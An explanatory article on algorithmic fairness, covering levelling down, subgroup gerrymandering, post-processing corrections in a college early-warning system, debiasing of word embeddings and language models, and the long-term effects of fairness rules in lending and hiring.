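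This limits every method that adjusts outputs. Such a method uses only the score and the group, so it adds no new information about anyone. Once the thresholds are well chosen, it can only exchange one kind of error for another or move errors between groups. Reducing errors for everyone requires better information. If PPV in the example rose to 0.9 and the true positive rate stayed at 0.6, the false positive rates would fall to 6.7 and 1.7 per cent.

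### Levelling down

The men who lost their invitations to the lottery are a small example of levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-served group worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives a more alarming, hypothetical example, in which software that predicts lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can lower the threshold for Black patients, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. At some point the harm from extra false alarms outweighs the benefit, and a gap remains. The developers could still close it by moving some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", but more cancers would then go untreated and no Black patient would be better off.

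This can happen without anyone intending it. A parity rule requires two rates to be equal but doesn't set their level. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies the rule, and changing borderline decisions in both groups reduces accuracy the least. The software therefore promotes borderline members of one group and demotes borderline members of the other.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found levelling down in both, including in an example of reweighting. Fairness reports usually give only the difference between groups, which hides levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite research on image models in which most corrections had a worse effect, narrowing the gap by finding fewer true cases in every group.

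Lowering one group's rate is sometimes unavoidable. If the company has 90 interview slots, inviting more women means inviting fewer men, and Mittelstadt and colleagues accept such losses where they are necessary to help someone else. They also allow for levelling down as a protest, as when Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Neither argument applies to the cancer software, because missing tumours in white patients does not help Black patients.

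They propose instead a minimum rate constraint, which requires the model to find, say, at least 75 per cent of cases in every group. Lowering one group's rate does not help meet this constraint. They tested it on census data by raising the minimum share of each group that had to receive a positive prediction. The women's share rose until it reached the men's, and after that the two rose together. The constraint needs only a separate threshold for each group, so a buyer can apply it to a finished model. It typically reduces accuracy more than ordinary parity does for the same gap, and in medicine it also means paying for extra scans.

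*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* also proposes combining equality with a baseline for each group, so that levelling down can't count as a solution. Other safeguards work during training. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) proves that its method leaves no group with a higher expected loss than under the original model, as long as the original is among the models available to the method. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) searches only among models where any improvement for one group would harm another, then picks the fairest by the user's preferred measure.

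So levelling down is a fault in how people write the constraint, and they can avoid it. But the targets for Meta's correction of its ad delivery had no safeguard against it, according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025).

### Subgroups

A correction also needs a list of groups, and the list can be too short. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe a model that selects every black man and every white woman and nobody else. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, the model selects half of all men, women, black people and white people, but it rejects every black woman. Checking every combination quickly becomes difficult because the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Kearns and colleagues proved that no efficient method is likely to work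 in every case, although ordinary learning algorithms did well at finding the worst-treated subgroups in real data.

Smirnov, Lemmerich and Strohmaier (2020) showed in *Quota-based debiasing can decrease representation of already underrepresented groups* that correcting for one attribute can even make a subgroup's position worse. Their model uses coloured shapes, but it can also be applied to hiring. Suppose an employer marks down everyone who cares for children by 1.5 standard deviations and marks women up by 0.5. True ability is the same in every group. Half the applicants are women, half are carers, and 80 per cent of the carers are women. Women then score lower than men on average, because so many of them are marked down for caring.

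If the employer takes the top fifth, a quota that gives women half the places has these effects:

| | Selected without quota | Selected with quota |
|---|---|---|
| Women who don't care for children | 50% | 59% |
| Men who don't care for children | 31% | 25% |
| Women who care for children | 7% | 10% |
| Men who care for children | 2.2% | 1.4% |

The quota corrects for gender, but the cause of the bias is a penalty for caring. As a result, it helps mothers a little, but it also helps childless women, who already did best, and hurts the group that already did worst, fathers who care for their children.

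Smirnov and colleagues found the same pattern in real records. Among 5,779 City of Chicago employees, a quota for women in the best-paid positions would have reduced the share of those positions held by men working part-time, who already held few of them. These calculations cover only who would fill the positions, not what a quota might change later, such as who applies.

### Six corrections at one college

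Colleges buy early warning systems that predict which new students will finish their programmes, so that advisers can contact those at risk. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested what a college can do about unfairness in such a system when the supplier controls the model. It used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, Canada, covering 2008 to 2023.

The researchers couldn't run corrections on the college's own system, so they trained a model of the same type on the college's data and treated it as a sealed product that none of their six methods could inspect or retrain. Five methods used only the model's scores, the students' groups and, where necessary, recorded outcomes. The sixth, bias mitigation, also used the college's student data to build a stand-in model. The researchers corrected for age, gender and residency one at a time and measured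 the results on 42,138 students whose records they had held back.

| Method | What it does | Predictions changed: age | Gender | Residency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GetFair | Tunes one threshold for everybody | 1,189 | 942 | 942 |
| Decoupled classifiers | Adjusts the scores separately for each group | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Reject option | Relabels students with scores from 0.4 to 0.6 | 1,693 | 1,688 | 1,141 |
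| Modification with bias scores | Flips the predictions that it rates as most biased | 0 | 4,842 | 76 |
| Bias mitigation | Uses the stand-in model to ask how a prediction would change if the student's group did | 86 | 0 | 706 |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Sets each group's threshold so that about half pass | 14,326 | 14,329 | 15,485 |

In this study, a "positive" is a student the model expects to succeed. A false positive is therefore a struggling student no adviser contacts, and a false negative is a student who is doing well but takes up an adviser's time.

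GetFair and the decoupled classifiers kept their accuracy mainly by changing very little. Group-balanced conformal prediction changed about a third of all predictions. It brought the groups' positive rates close together, but only by flagging 44 to 50 per cent of each group, when advisers can handle roughly 8 to 25 per cent of students. This result is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because McConvey and colleagues chose the target. A target of 85 per cent would have flagged 15 per cent of each group.

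The gender correction that used modification with bias scores is more troubling. It raised the share of successful students whom the model recognised from 96.6 to 99.8 per cent for women and from 93.1 to 99.5 per cent for men, which almost closed the gap. But it also raised the share of struggling students whom the model missed, from 56.1 to 83.7 per cent for women and from 40.6 to 73.4 per cent for men. The published rates imply that about seven in ten of the changed predictions took a struggling student off the advisers' lists.

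McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the numbers on the college's dashboard converge while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. They don't use the term to imply deliberate deceit. An administrator who looked only at equal opportunity would see a success.

Two implementations, reject option and bias mitigation, widened the gap in predicted success between international and domestic students. The uncorrected model predicted success for 91.6 per cent of international students and 75.6 per cent of domestic students, but the code for both methods treated the smallest group, here international students, as the disadvantaged one. The reject option raised the international rate to 92.1 per cent and cut the domestic rate to 71.3 per cent. Bias mitigation raised the international rate to 95.6 per cent, and the share of struggling international students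 whom the model missed rose from 56.3 to 77.3 per cent.

Neither error is inherent in relabelling. The reject-option code in IBM's AIF360 toolkit requires the user to name the unprivileged group. McConvey and colleagues reran both methods with a different rule, which treated the group with the lowest positive rate as disadvantaged. Bias mitigation then changed no predictions, because other parts of their version also assumed that the group being corrected would be a minority.

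The reject option did much better. The gap in positive rates fell from 16.1 points to 8.6. Among successful students, the gap in recognition fell from 6 points to about 1. The model missed 49.9 per cent of struggling domestic students, up from 43.8, and 46.2 per cent of struggling international students, down from 56.3. That is roughly 500 more domestic students missed and 280 fewer international ones. It isn't clear whether the college should want that trade-off. A low positive rate means that advisers contact more of a group, which helps those who are struggling and may stigmatise those who aren't. McConvey and colleagues say that neither size nor positive rate shows who is disadvantaged.

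No method clearly helped the smallest group, the 42 students in the test set whose gender the college recorded as unknown. The uncorrected model correctly predicted success for about 67 per cent of those who succeeded, but with so few students the true figure could plausibly lie between 43 and 88 per cent.

The study covered only one college and used a replica of the sealed product, which nobody could check against the real system's predictions. The researchers had to simplify or adapt several methods, so some failures may be due to those changes. The records lacked usable data on race, disability and income, and they counted students who moved to another institution as unsuccessful, like those who failed. The exact percentages therefore won't carry over to other colleges. Results elsewhere will probably still depend on who counts as disadvantaged, because any relabelling method requires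 a definition of that group.

### When a buyer controls nothing else

Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only when better features and more data are no longer an option. A college with a supplier's contract and a new intake in September may well be in that position. It can change a threshold the same day without the supplier's help, and some students will get a call from an adviser that they would not otherwise have received.

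To do this well, the college has to decide which error does more harm and which group bears too much of it, then count both kinds of error in every group before and after the change. It also needs recorded outcomes to set the thresholds, and those records may be faulty. Adjusting the thresholds doesn't change the score itself, so the college will have to repeat the work whenever the supplier updates the model or the student body changes.

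## Does debiasing a language model remove stereotypes or hide them?

The hiring model in earlier sections gives each applicant one score, and an engineer can inspect the score and move a threshold. A language model, which learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, has no such single score, because the same model may do tasks as different as sorting CVs and drafting school reports. Engineers therefore try to change the associations it has learned, or how it expresses them. Researchers first tried this on word embeddings, a simpler technology that came before today's chat models.

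### Taking gender out of word vectors

A word embedding turns each word into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Words that occur in similar contexts get arrows that point in similar directions. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) examined a popular embedding learned from Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. The step from "woman" to "man" was almost the same as the step from "queen" to "king", and was also close to the step from "homemaker" to "computer programmer".

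They took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", subtracted one arrow from the other, and calculated the direction g that best summarised the ten differences. Every arrow has length 1, so the product w·g lies between −1 and 1 and measures how far the word w leans towards one gender. For each word that ought to be neutral, they subtracted the leaning part and stretched the remainder back to length 1:

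new w = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

A further step adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that "babysit" was equally close to both. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", kept their gender.

Before the correction, most raters saw a gender stereotype in 19 per cent of the embedding's top 150 analogies between "she" and "he", compared with 6 per cent afterwards. For "he is to doctor as she is to", the original embedding returned "nurse" and the corrected one returned "physician". The corrected embedding did about as well as the original on standard tests of word meaning. But the researchers had generated the analogies from the difference between "she" and "he", which is nearly the direction they had removed, so this kind of test can easily miss gender information stored elsewhere.

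### What the projection left behind

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for that information in the distances between supposedly neutral words. Some invented numbers show why it survives. Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" each have a gender component of 0.3, while "engineer" has −0.3. The similarity between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, and for "nurse" it is 0.60 with "receptionist" and 0.20 with "engineer". After the correction these become:

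- nurse and receptionist: (0.60 − 0.09) / 0.91 = 0.56
- nurse and engineer: (0.20 + 0.09) / 0.91 = 0.32

"Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still much closer to "receptionist" than to "engineer". Most occupations in the real embedding moved less than this, because their gender component averaged only 0.08 in absolute value.

Gonen and Goldberg ran two main tests. In the first, they took the 500 words that had originally leaned most male and the 500 that had leaned most female, and had a program sort them into two clusters without any information about gender. In the second, they trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict which way a word had originally leaned, then tested it on 4,000 others, where guessing would be right half the time. They ran both tests on Bolukbasi and colleagues' embedding and on one by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, who had tried to confine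 gender to a single number during training so that users could delete it.

| | Clusters match gender | Classifier is right |
|---|---|---|
| Google News embedding, original | 99.9% | 98.25% |
| The same, corrected after training | 92.5% | 88.88% |
| Ordinary embedding, for comparison with Zhao's | 100% | 98.65% |
| Zhao's embedding, corrected during training | 85.6% | 96.53% |

Correcting bias during training instead of afterward didn't solve the problem, because both methods defined bias the same way. A program that screens CVs could still learn to prefer men by using a cluster of male-leaning words, even if none of those words was close to "he".

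Some of this clustering reflects meaning rather than prejudice. The words with the strongest female lean included "breastfeeding" and "bra", and an embedding should keep that information. The results for occupations are harder to explain this way. Gonen and Goldberg counted how many of each occupation's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male. In the Google News embedding, debiasing reduced the correlation between that count and the occupation's own original lean only from 0.747 to 0.606.

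Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed the problem and called it indirect bias. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and removing the gender direction eliminated about two thirds of its similarity to "softball". They reported encouraging examples like this one but had no reliable way to measure how much indirect bias remained.

### What preference training changes

Developers build a chat model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from the web and other sources, and picks up society's stereotypes in the process. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. When people do the comparing, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

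The second stage adjusts the model based on the answers that judges see. If they reject insults about an ethnic group, the model becomes less likely to produce such insults, and perhaps similar ones in other settings. Experiments are needed to determine whether this training also affects decisions in which nobody mentions ethnicity.

Preference training can change a model's behaviour. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, asked 77 models to complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models that had only been pretrained favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with further training did.

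### The same sentence in two dialects

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested how language models judge a person when dialect is the only clue to their race. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability the model gave to various adjectives. Because the two versions mean the same thing, any difference in those probabilities must come from the dialect. They also compared unpaired tweets, which differ in topic as well, and got similar results.

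The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. All five matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7 per cent of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in Standard American English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, they chose a death sentence in 27.7 and 22.8 per cent of cases, respectively. No court tries people this way, so the figures show a prejudice but not how often it would decide a real case. Prejudice against dialects in general, or against non-standard spelling, did not explain the results.

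To isolate the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with its successor GPT-3.5. They used a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive) to score the adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

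The improvement in the first row is large, while the change in the second could easily be chance. Hofmann and colleagues correctly conclude that human feedback widens the gap between overt and covert stereotypes, but it does so by making the overt ones more favorable. They also suggest that models with human feedback have stronger covert prejudice, which this comparison doesn't establish. The comparison also rests on a single pair of models, which may have differed in other ways.

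They attribute this to common preference-training datasets, which contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. If so, developers could add some. That might remove the prejudice, or it might only teach the model to be careful about dialect, as it already is about other subjects.

### Word pairs and job offers

Psychologists have a similar difficulty with people, who may reject a stereotype in a questionnaire and still act on it. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly someone pairs, for example, male names with words about careers. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea for chat models. PNAS published it in 2025 as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*.

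They began with a model that seemed to have no problem. BBQ, a widely used benchmark, includes questions about two people that the text gives too little information to answer. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave it lists of words and asked it to write one of two names or labels beside each. With the labels "girl" and "boy", they scored the result like this:

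bias = share of the girl's words that fit the stereotype + share of the boy's words that fit it − 1

In one run, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects evenly between a girl and a boy. It gave the girl five humanities and two sciences, and the boy five sciences and two humanities, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. When given 16 pleasant and unpleasant words and the labels "white" and "black", it assigned every pleasant word to "white" and every unpleasant one to "black", for the maximum score of 1.

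A person who knows a stereotype but rejects it could produce the same lists, so Bai and colleagues also tested decisions. They had the model write short profiles of two job candidates, one black and one white, and then recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. GPT-4 tended to recommend the white candidate for the executive job. Across eight models and 33,600 prompts, they found stereotyped word pairings for 19 of 21 stereotypes and discriminatory decisions for the same number, although the decisions were less biased. The models declined to answer about a fifth of the time.

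GPT-4 was much fairer when the researchers asked it about one person at a time, and it nearly always agreed that a female student should study science. The stereotype appeared mainly when the model had to divide two roles between two people. An audit that scores each applicant separately could therefore miss a bias that appears when a manager asks the model to choose between finalists.

The evidence linking word pairs to decisions is weaker than the evidence for each result separately. The odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high at a score of 1 on the word test as at 0, but for this analysis GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so the word list it had already written may have influenced its decision.

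### Seven newer models

These experiments used older models, but later work has found the same split between direct and indirect tests. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) compared explicit and implicit bias within the same model by asking it to reflect on its own word associations, and found that larger models had less explicit but more implicit bias.

The broadest recent test is Kumar, Gupta and colleagues' *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026). It tested seven models, mostly their makers' smaller and cheaper ones, with about 45,000 prompts on nine kinds of bias, including caste and accent. All six authors work for Enkrypt AI, an AI security company that could gain from evidence that ordinary bias tests are inadequate.

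They gave each model seven tasks. Two were explicit, such as choosing which of two people from different castes should eat with the village elders. Four were implicit, such as filling the blank in a sentence about a person who was "pure and sacred". The seventh was to write longer texts. The stereotype score is the share of answered prompts that got the stereotyped answer.

| Model | Explicit tasks | Implicit tasks |
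|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Grok-4.1-fast, without reasoning | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Grok-4.1-fast, with reasoning | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The paper's scores don't support its abstract, which describes models that counter stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones. Four of the seven models gave more stereotyped answers on the explicit tasks, and none averaged below 0.5 on them. When models answered the questions about decisions, they chose the stereotyped option 98 per cent of the time. Even the largest gap in the abstract, 0.43, is in the opposite direction to the one described, with GPT-5.4-mini scoring 1.00 on decisions and 0.57 on completing sentences.

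The design of several tasks also makes the scores hard to interpret. In the other explicit task, models judged which of two sentences was more plausible, and the sentence about the marginalised group always came first. A model that tends to pick the second sentence would therefore look fair. In the task modelled on the Implicit Association Test, the model is instructed to assign roles "based on common societal perceptions", so a stereotyped answer follows the instructions. Even so, GPT-5.4-mini gave the lower-status role to the marginalised person only 7 per cent of the time, while Kimi-K2 did so 98 per cent of the time. Another task offers a stereotyped, a neutral and an irrelevant continuation, so a model that picks at random would score about 0.33, not 0.5.

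Kumar and colleagues' finding about refusals is firmer. On the decision task, models refused 16 per cent of prompts on average, and when they answered, they almost never chose the person from the less privileged group. The prompt demanded a one-word choice, so refusing was nearly the only way to avoid the stereotype. Refusal would be a fragile safeguard, because a company that reworded its prompt until the model answered would probably get the stereotyped choice.

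Models also refused to complete insulting sentences more often than flattering ones. When the blank called for a caste that was "polluted" or something equally insulting, they refused 8.7 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent when it called for one that was "pure". For race, the figures were 13.6 and 3.4 per cent. The models that answered nearly always completed both kinds of sentence with the expected group. Training a model to avoid insults may not stop it from praising the groups at the top, and that praise alone is enough to rank them above the others.

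Changing the wording can matter as much as changing the task. In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) compared opposite framings of the same stereotype, such as "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men". On BBQ, eight smaller open models showed about twice as much bias on average when the question was negative. Existing prompts that tell a model to be fair reduced the average bias but often left the difference between wordings in place.

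Lim and colleagues' remedy prompts the model to consider the opposite wording, write fairness guidelines for itself and revise its answer. On BBQ, this reduced both the bias and the difference between wordings by more than 90 per cent. The remedy changes only the prompt, so the model is as biased as before when someone uses it without those steps.

### Editing the model's internal state

Other researchers have since applied the idea of a gender direction to chat models. As a chat model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found directions in these activations that correlate with race and gender, and neutralised them while the model assessed job candidates.

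Simple instructions against discrimination had seemed to work in earlier hiring tests. But when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture and an order to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared. The gaps favoured black candidates over white ones and women over men, so a hidden version of the traditional stereotype can't be the whole explanation. Editing the activations cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case and usually to below 1, even though the researchers had found the directions they edited using simple artificial examples.

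This is better evidence than the embedding work had, because the test measured hiring decisions rather than the direction the method had removed. The edit also acts on the information that produces the disparity, whereas a separate threshold for each group only compensates for the disparity afterwards. But the edit doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so the gaps would return if someone switched the edit off. Gonen and Goldberg's objection may apply too, since other traces of race and gender could remain in the activations and affect a different task. Customers who rent a closed model over the internet also can't edit its activations.

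### Training a model to catch itself

*Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) changed the weights instead, mainly in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether such models correct biased reasoning, the researchers forced them to begin with a prejudiced thought, for example that a chief executive needs to be dominant and so the male candidate is the better choice. In 12 to 33 per cent of cases the model then wrote something like "wait" or "but", though it usually still reached the biased conclusion.

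Their training method gives the model two continuations of the same reasoning, one that follows the stereotype and one that corrects it, and rewards the model for making the correction more likely. The reward covers only the steps after the stereotype appears, so that the model doesn't also unlearn the sound reasoning before it. Finally, the model generates new training examples by revising its own biased answers, and the researchers keep only the examples on which successive revisions agree.

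On 1,000 ordinary BBQ questions, the model's errors fell from 89 before training to 26 after. Errors involving stereotyped reasoning fell from about 26 to about 6, though their share of all errors fell only from 29.2 to 23.1 per cent. These figures don't count cases where the model reasoned from a stereotype and still gave the right answer.

The researchers had also used 10,000 BBQ examples in training, so the model had already seen questions like those in the benchmark. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. The score rose from 52.2 to 65.8 on a set of credit decisions and from 68.8 to 71.2 on CrowS-Pairs, which tests for stereotypes in sentences, but fell slightly, from 72.4 to 72.1, on a set of online comments. Some of what the model learned therefore carries over to other tests. But it learned to detect a stereotype and correct for it, which it would probably not need to do if the association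 were gone.

### Cleaning the text a model learns from

If stereotypes come from the pretraining text, developers could try to remove them there. Hofmann and colleagues point out that developers already do this for overt racism, which their filters can detect. Prejudice about dialect is harder to filter because much of it is conveyed by who gets mocked and the contexts in which a dialect appears, so few individual sentences would look objectionable.

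In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Ryan Steed and colleagues (2022) tested a related idea, that reducing bias in a pretrained model makes the systems other developers build from it fairer. They reduced the bias in a pretrained model, trained it further on two tasks (predicting people's occupations from their biographies and detecting toxic comments), and measured how it then treated different groups. Reducing bias in the pretrained model made little difference to the final disparities, which depended more on bias in the data for the new task.

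But pretraining still mattered. Changing only how often groups and labels occurred together in the new data did not fix the disparities in a pretrained model, so an engineer who corrects just one of the two stages may achieve very little. The classifiers were small by present standards, and the result may not hold for a large chat model that people use without further training.

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, argue that cleaner data would not be enough, because models exaggerate the biases in their data and can also form new ones. (Lehr owns shares in a company that works on debiasing, though not on language models.) Part of their evidence comes from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. In that study, models that had to select people from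 invented groups came to favour some groups over others, although the candidates were equally good. The training text could not have contained stereotypes about those groups, so at least some bias comes from how a model learns from its own choices, and filtering the pretraining data can't prevent it.

### When the right answer depends on the group

All these remedies could also go too far. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang et al., 2025) argues that a fair model must sometimes treat groups differently. American conscription law applies to men and not to women, so a model that gives both the same answer about it is wrong. Calling a Muslim a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one, because it repeats an existing slur.

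They wrote 16,000 questions to test whether models draw such distinctions where they should and avoid them elsewhere. Across ten models, they found that this ability is separate from fairness as the usual benchmarks measure it, and that existing debiasing methods can make it worse. They also separate questions about facts, such as the conscription law, from questions about values, on which reasonable people may disagree.

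A model that ignored sex and ethnicity could make the same mistake with HbA1c, the diabetes measure. Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided a simple version of this mistake by listing words that were gendered by definition, so their embedding still paired ovarian cancer with women and prostate cancer with men. But nobody can write such a list for every question people might ask a chat model.

### What it would take to show that a stereotype has gone

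The root cause of a disparity inside a language model could be a stored association, for instance between a dialect and laziness, or the model's use of that association in making decisions. A model needs information about the stereotype to recognise a racist joke or help a historian, which is why Bai and colleagues say they wouldn't necessarily want a model with no implicit bias. But it doesn't need to use the stereotype to rank job applicants. Removing that use would remove the cause of the disparity within the system, even if the association remained.

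To show that debiasing removed a stereotype, testers must examine situations that the debiasing did not target. If developers debiased the model using names, testers should try dialects, colleges and hobbies. They should also reword the questions and ask the model to choose between people as well as rate them separately. They should report refusals separately from answers, because a model that passes only by refusing has not learned to decide fairly.

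Testers also need to examine the model's activations. They can train a classifier on them, as Gonen and Goldberg did with word vectors, to see whether it can still recover a person's group. Even if it can, the model may not use that information. A better test is to change the information directly, for example by changing a black applicant's activations to what they would be for a white applicant, and check whether the decision changes. Testers can then train the model further on a balanced, unrelated task. If the old disparity comes back, the correction had only suppressed it.

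Few outsiders can do any of this for the most widely used models. Marin-Llobet and colleagues want developers to give bias researchers copies of each model from successive stages of training, so that researchers could see whether a stereotype arose in pretraining and how later stages affected it.

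## Do fairness rules narrow the gap between groups over time?

Demographic parity and equal opportunity compare groups at the moment of a decision, but the decision also affects people's lives afterward. A loan can help someone build a good credit record or push them into default, and workers may seek training if they have a chance of promotion. Those changes then appear in the records that engineers use to train the next model. If a fairness rule makes the groups' circumstances more alike, a bank may eventually stop needing it. Otherwise the bank will have to keep correcting the same disparity, or a larger one.

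The best-known studies of these effects use mathematical models and simulations, some of which start from real records. They show what could happen and under which conditions, but not how often it happens.

### When a loan hurts the borrower

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled one round of lending. Each applicant has a credit score x, and ρ(x) is the probability that someone with that score repays. Repaying raises the score by c₊ points and defaulting lowers it by c₋ points, so the expected change is

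Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) − c₋(1 − ρ(x))

In the simulations, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting removes 150. A borrower with a 60 per cent chance of repaying loses 15 points on average (0.6 × 75 − 0.4 × 150). Borrowers gain on average only if their chance of repaying is above two thirds. People who don't get a loan keep the same score.

Suppose a bank earns 1 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses 4 on each default. It then makes money on average only by lending to people with more than an 80 per cent chance of repaying. In this model, a borrower's score can rise on average at a lower chance than that, so a bank that maximises profit never lowers a group's mean score. But it also turns away people with a 70 per cent chance, whose scores would have risen on average.

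In an invented group of 100 people, 20 have a 90 per cent chance of repaying a loan, 20 have a 70 per cent chance, 20 have a 60 per cent chance and 40 have a 40 per cent chance. The bank lends first to those most likely to repay.

| Share of the group with loans | Change in the group's mean score |
|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 40% | +12 |
| 60% | +9 |
| 75% | 0 |
| 80% | −3 |

Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. The group's mean score rises as long as the bank lends to fewer than 75 per cent of the group's members, stays the same at 75 per cent and falls above that.

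A fairness rule moves the group along this curve by an amount that depends partly on the group's size. Suppose there is also a richer group, in which 80 per cent of people have a 90 per cent chance of repaying and the rest have a 40 per cent chance. Assume the bank makes as much profit as each rule allows.

| Poorer group's share of applicants | Rule | Poorer group: loans and score change | Richer group: loans and score change |
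|---|---|---|---|
| Any | None | 20%, +10.5 | 80%, +42 |
| 18% | Equal opportunity | 60%, +9 | 65%, +34 |
| 18% | Demographic parity | 80%, −3 | 80%, +42 |
| 40% | Equal opportunity | 40%, +12 | 47%, +25 |
| 40% | Demographic parity | 40%, +12 | 40%, +21 |

When the poorer group is small, demographic parity lowers that group's mean score, because the bank loses less by lending to too many poorer people than by turning away good customers in the richer group. When the poorer group is larger, the bank cuts lending to the richer group instead, and the poorer group does better than it would without a fairness rule.

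Liu and colleagues proved that both rules can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline for the disadvantaged group, and that neither rule is always better for it. Equal opportunity can lead the bank to lend to fewer of the group's members than it would without a rule. This can happen when creditworthiness varies so much within the group that the bank already lends to a larger share of its good borrowers than of the other group's.

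The gap can grow even when the poorer group's score rises. In every row of the example, the richer group gains more than the poorer one. The gap grows least where the bank refuses the most people in the richer group who would probably have repaid, which is levelling down again. When the poorer group is small, equal opportunity slows the growth of the gap but leaves that group slightly worse off than no rule would. Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, argue that decision-makers should state their long-term goal in ethical terms before they choose a rule, and then model the rule's later effects. In the example, the choice of rule depends on whether the goal is a higher score for the poorer group or a smaller gap.

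Liu and colleagues also tried their model on the 301,536 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the mean score of black borrowers, while equal opportunity left it about where profit maximisation did. When a default cost ten times as much, no rule caused a decline. The scores and repayment rates were real, but the researchers chose how much a borrower's score would change, 75 points up for repaying and 150 down for defaulting. They also left out a loan's other effects on borrowers, such as paying for a car that gets them to work.

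The results also depend on the bank judging people correctly. If it underestimates the disadvantaged group, it already lends them too little, and a fairness rule is more likely to help. The case for a rule is therefore stronger where the records are biased against the group, as when constraints were used to repair damaged training data.

### Can a hiring preference make itself unnecessary?

Economists studied a similar problem long before machine learning became common. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) asked whether a temporary preference for a disadvantaged group can have permanent benefits. In their model, two groups are equally able. Workers decide whether to train for a better job, and employers, who can't see who has trained, rely on an imperfect test.

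Suppose trained workers pass the test 70 per cent of the time, untrained workers fail it 80 per cent of the time, and all other results are unclear. The better job is worth 0.7 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Employers promote someone with an unclear result only if there is at least a 60 per cent chance that the person has trained.

If employers think well of a group, they promote its members on an unclear result. Training then raises a worker's chance of promotion from 20 to 100 per cent, which is worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so 56 per cent of the group train. About 66 per cent of its unclear results come from trained workers, so the employers were right to be lenient. If employers think badly of a group, they demand a clear pass. Training then raises the chance of promotion from 0 to 70 per cent, and only 49 per cent train. About 59 per cent of the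 unclear results come from trained workers, so the employers were right to be strict, but their low opinion of the group is accurate only because they acted on it.

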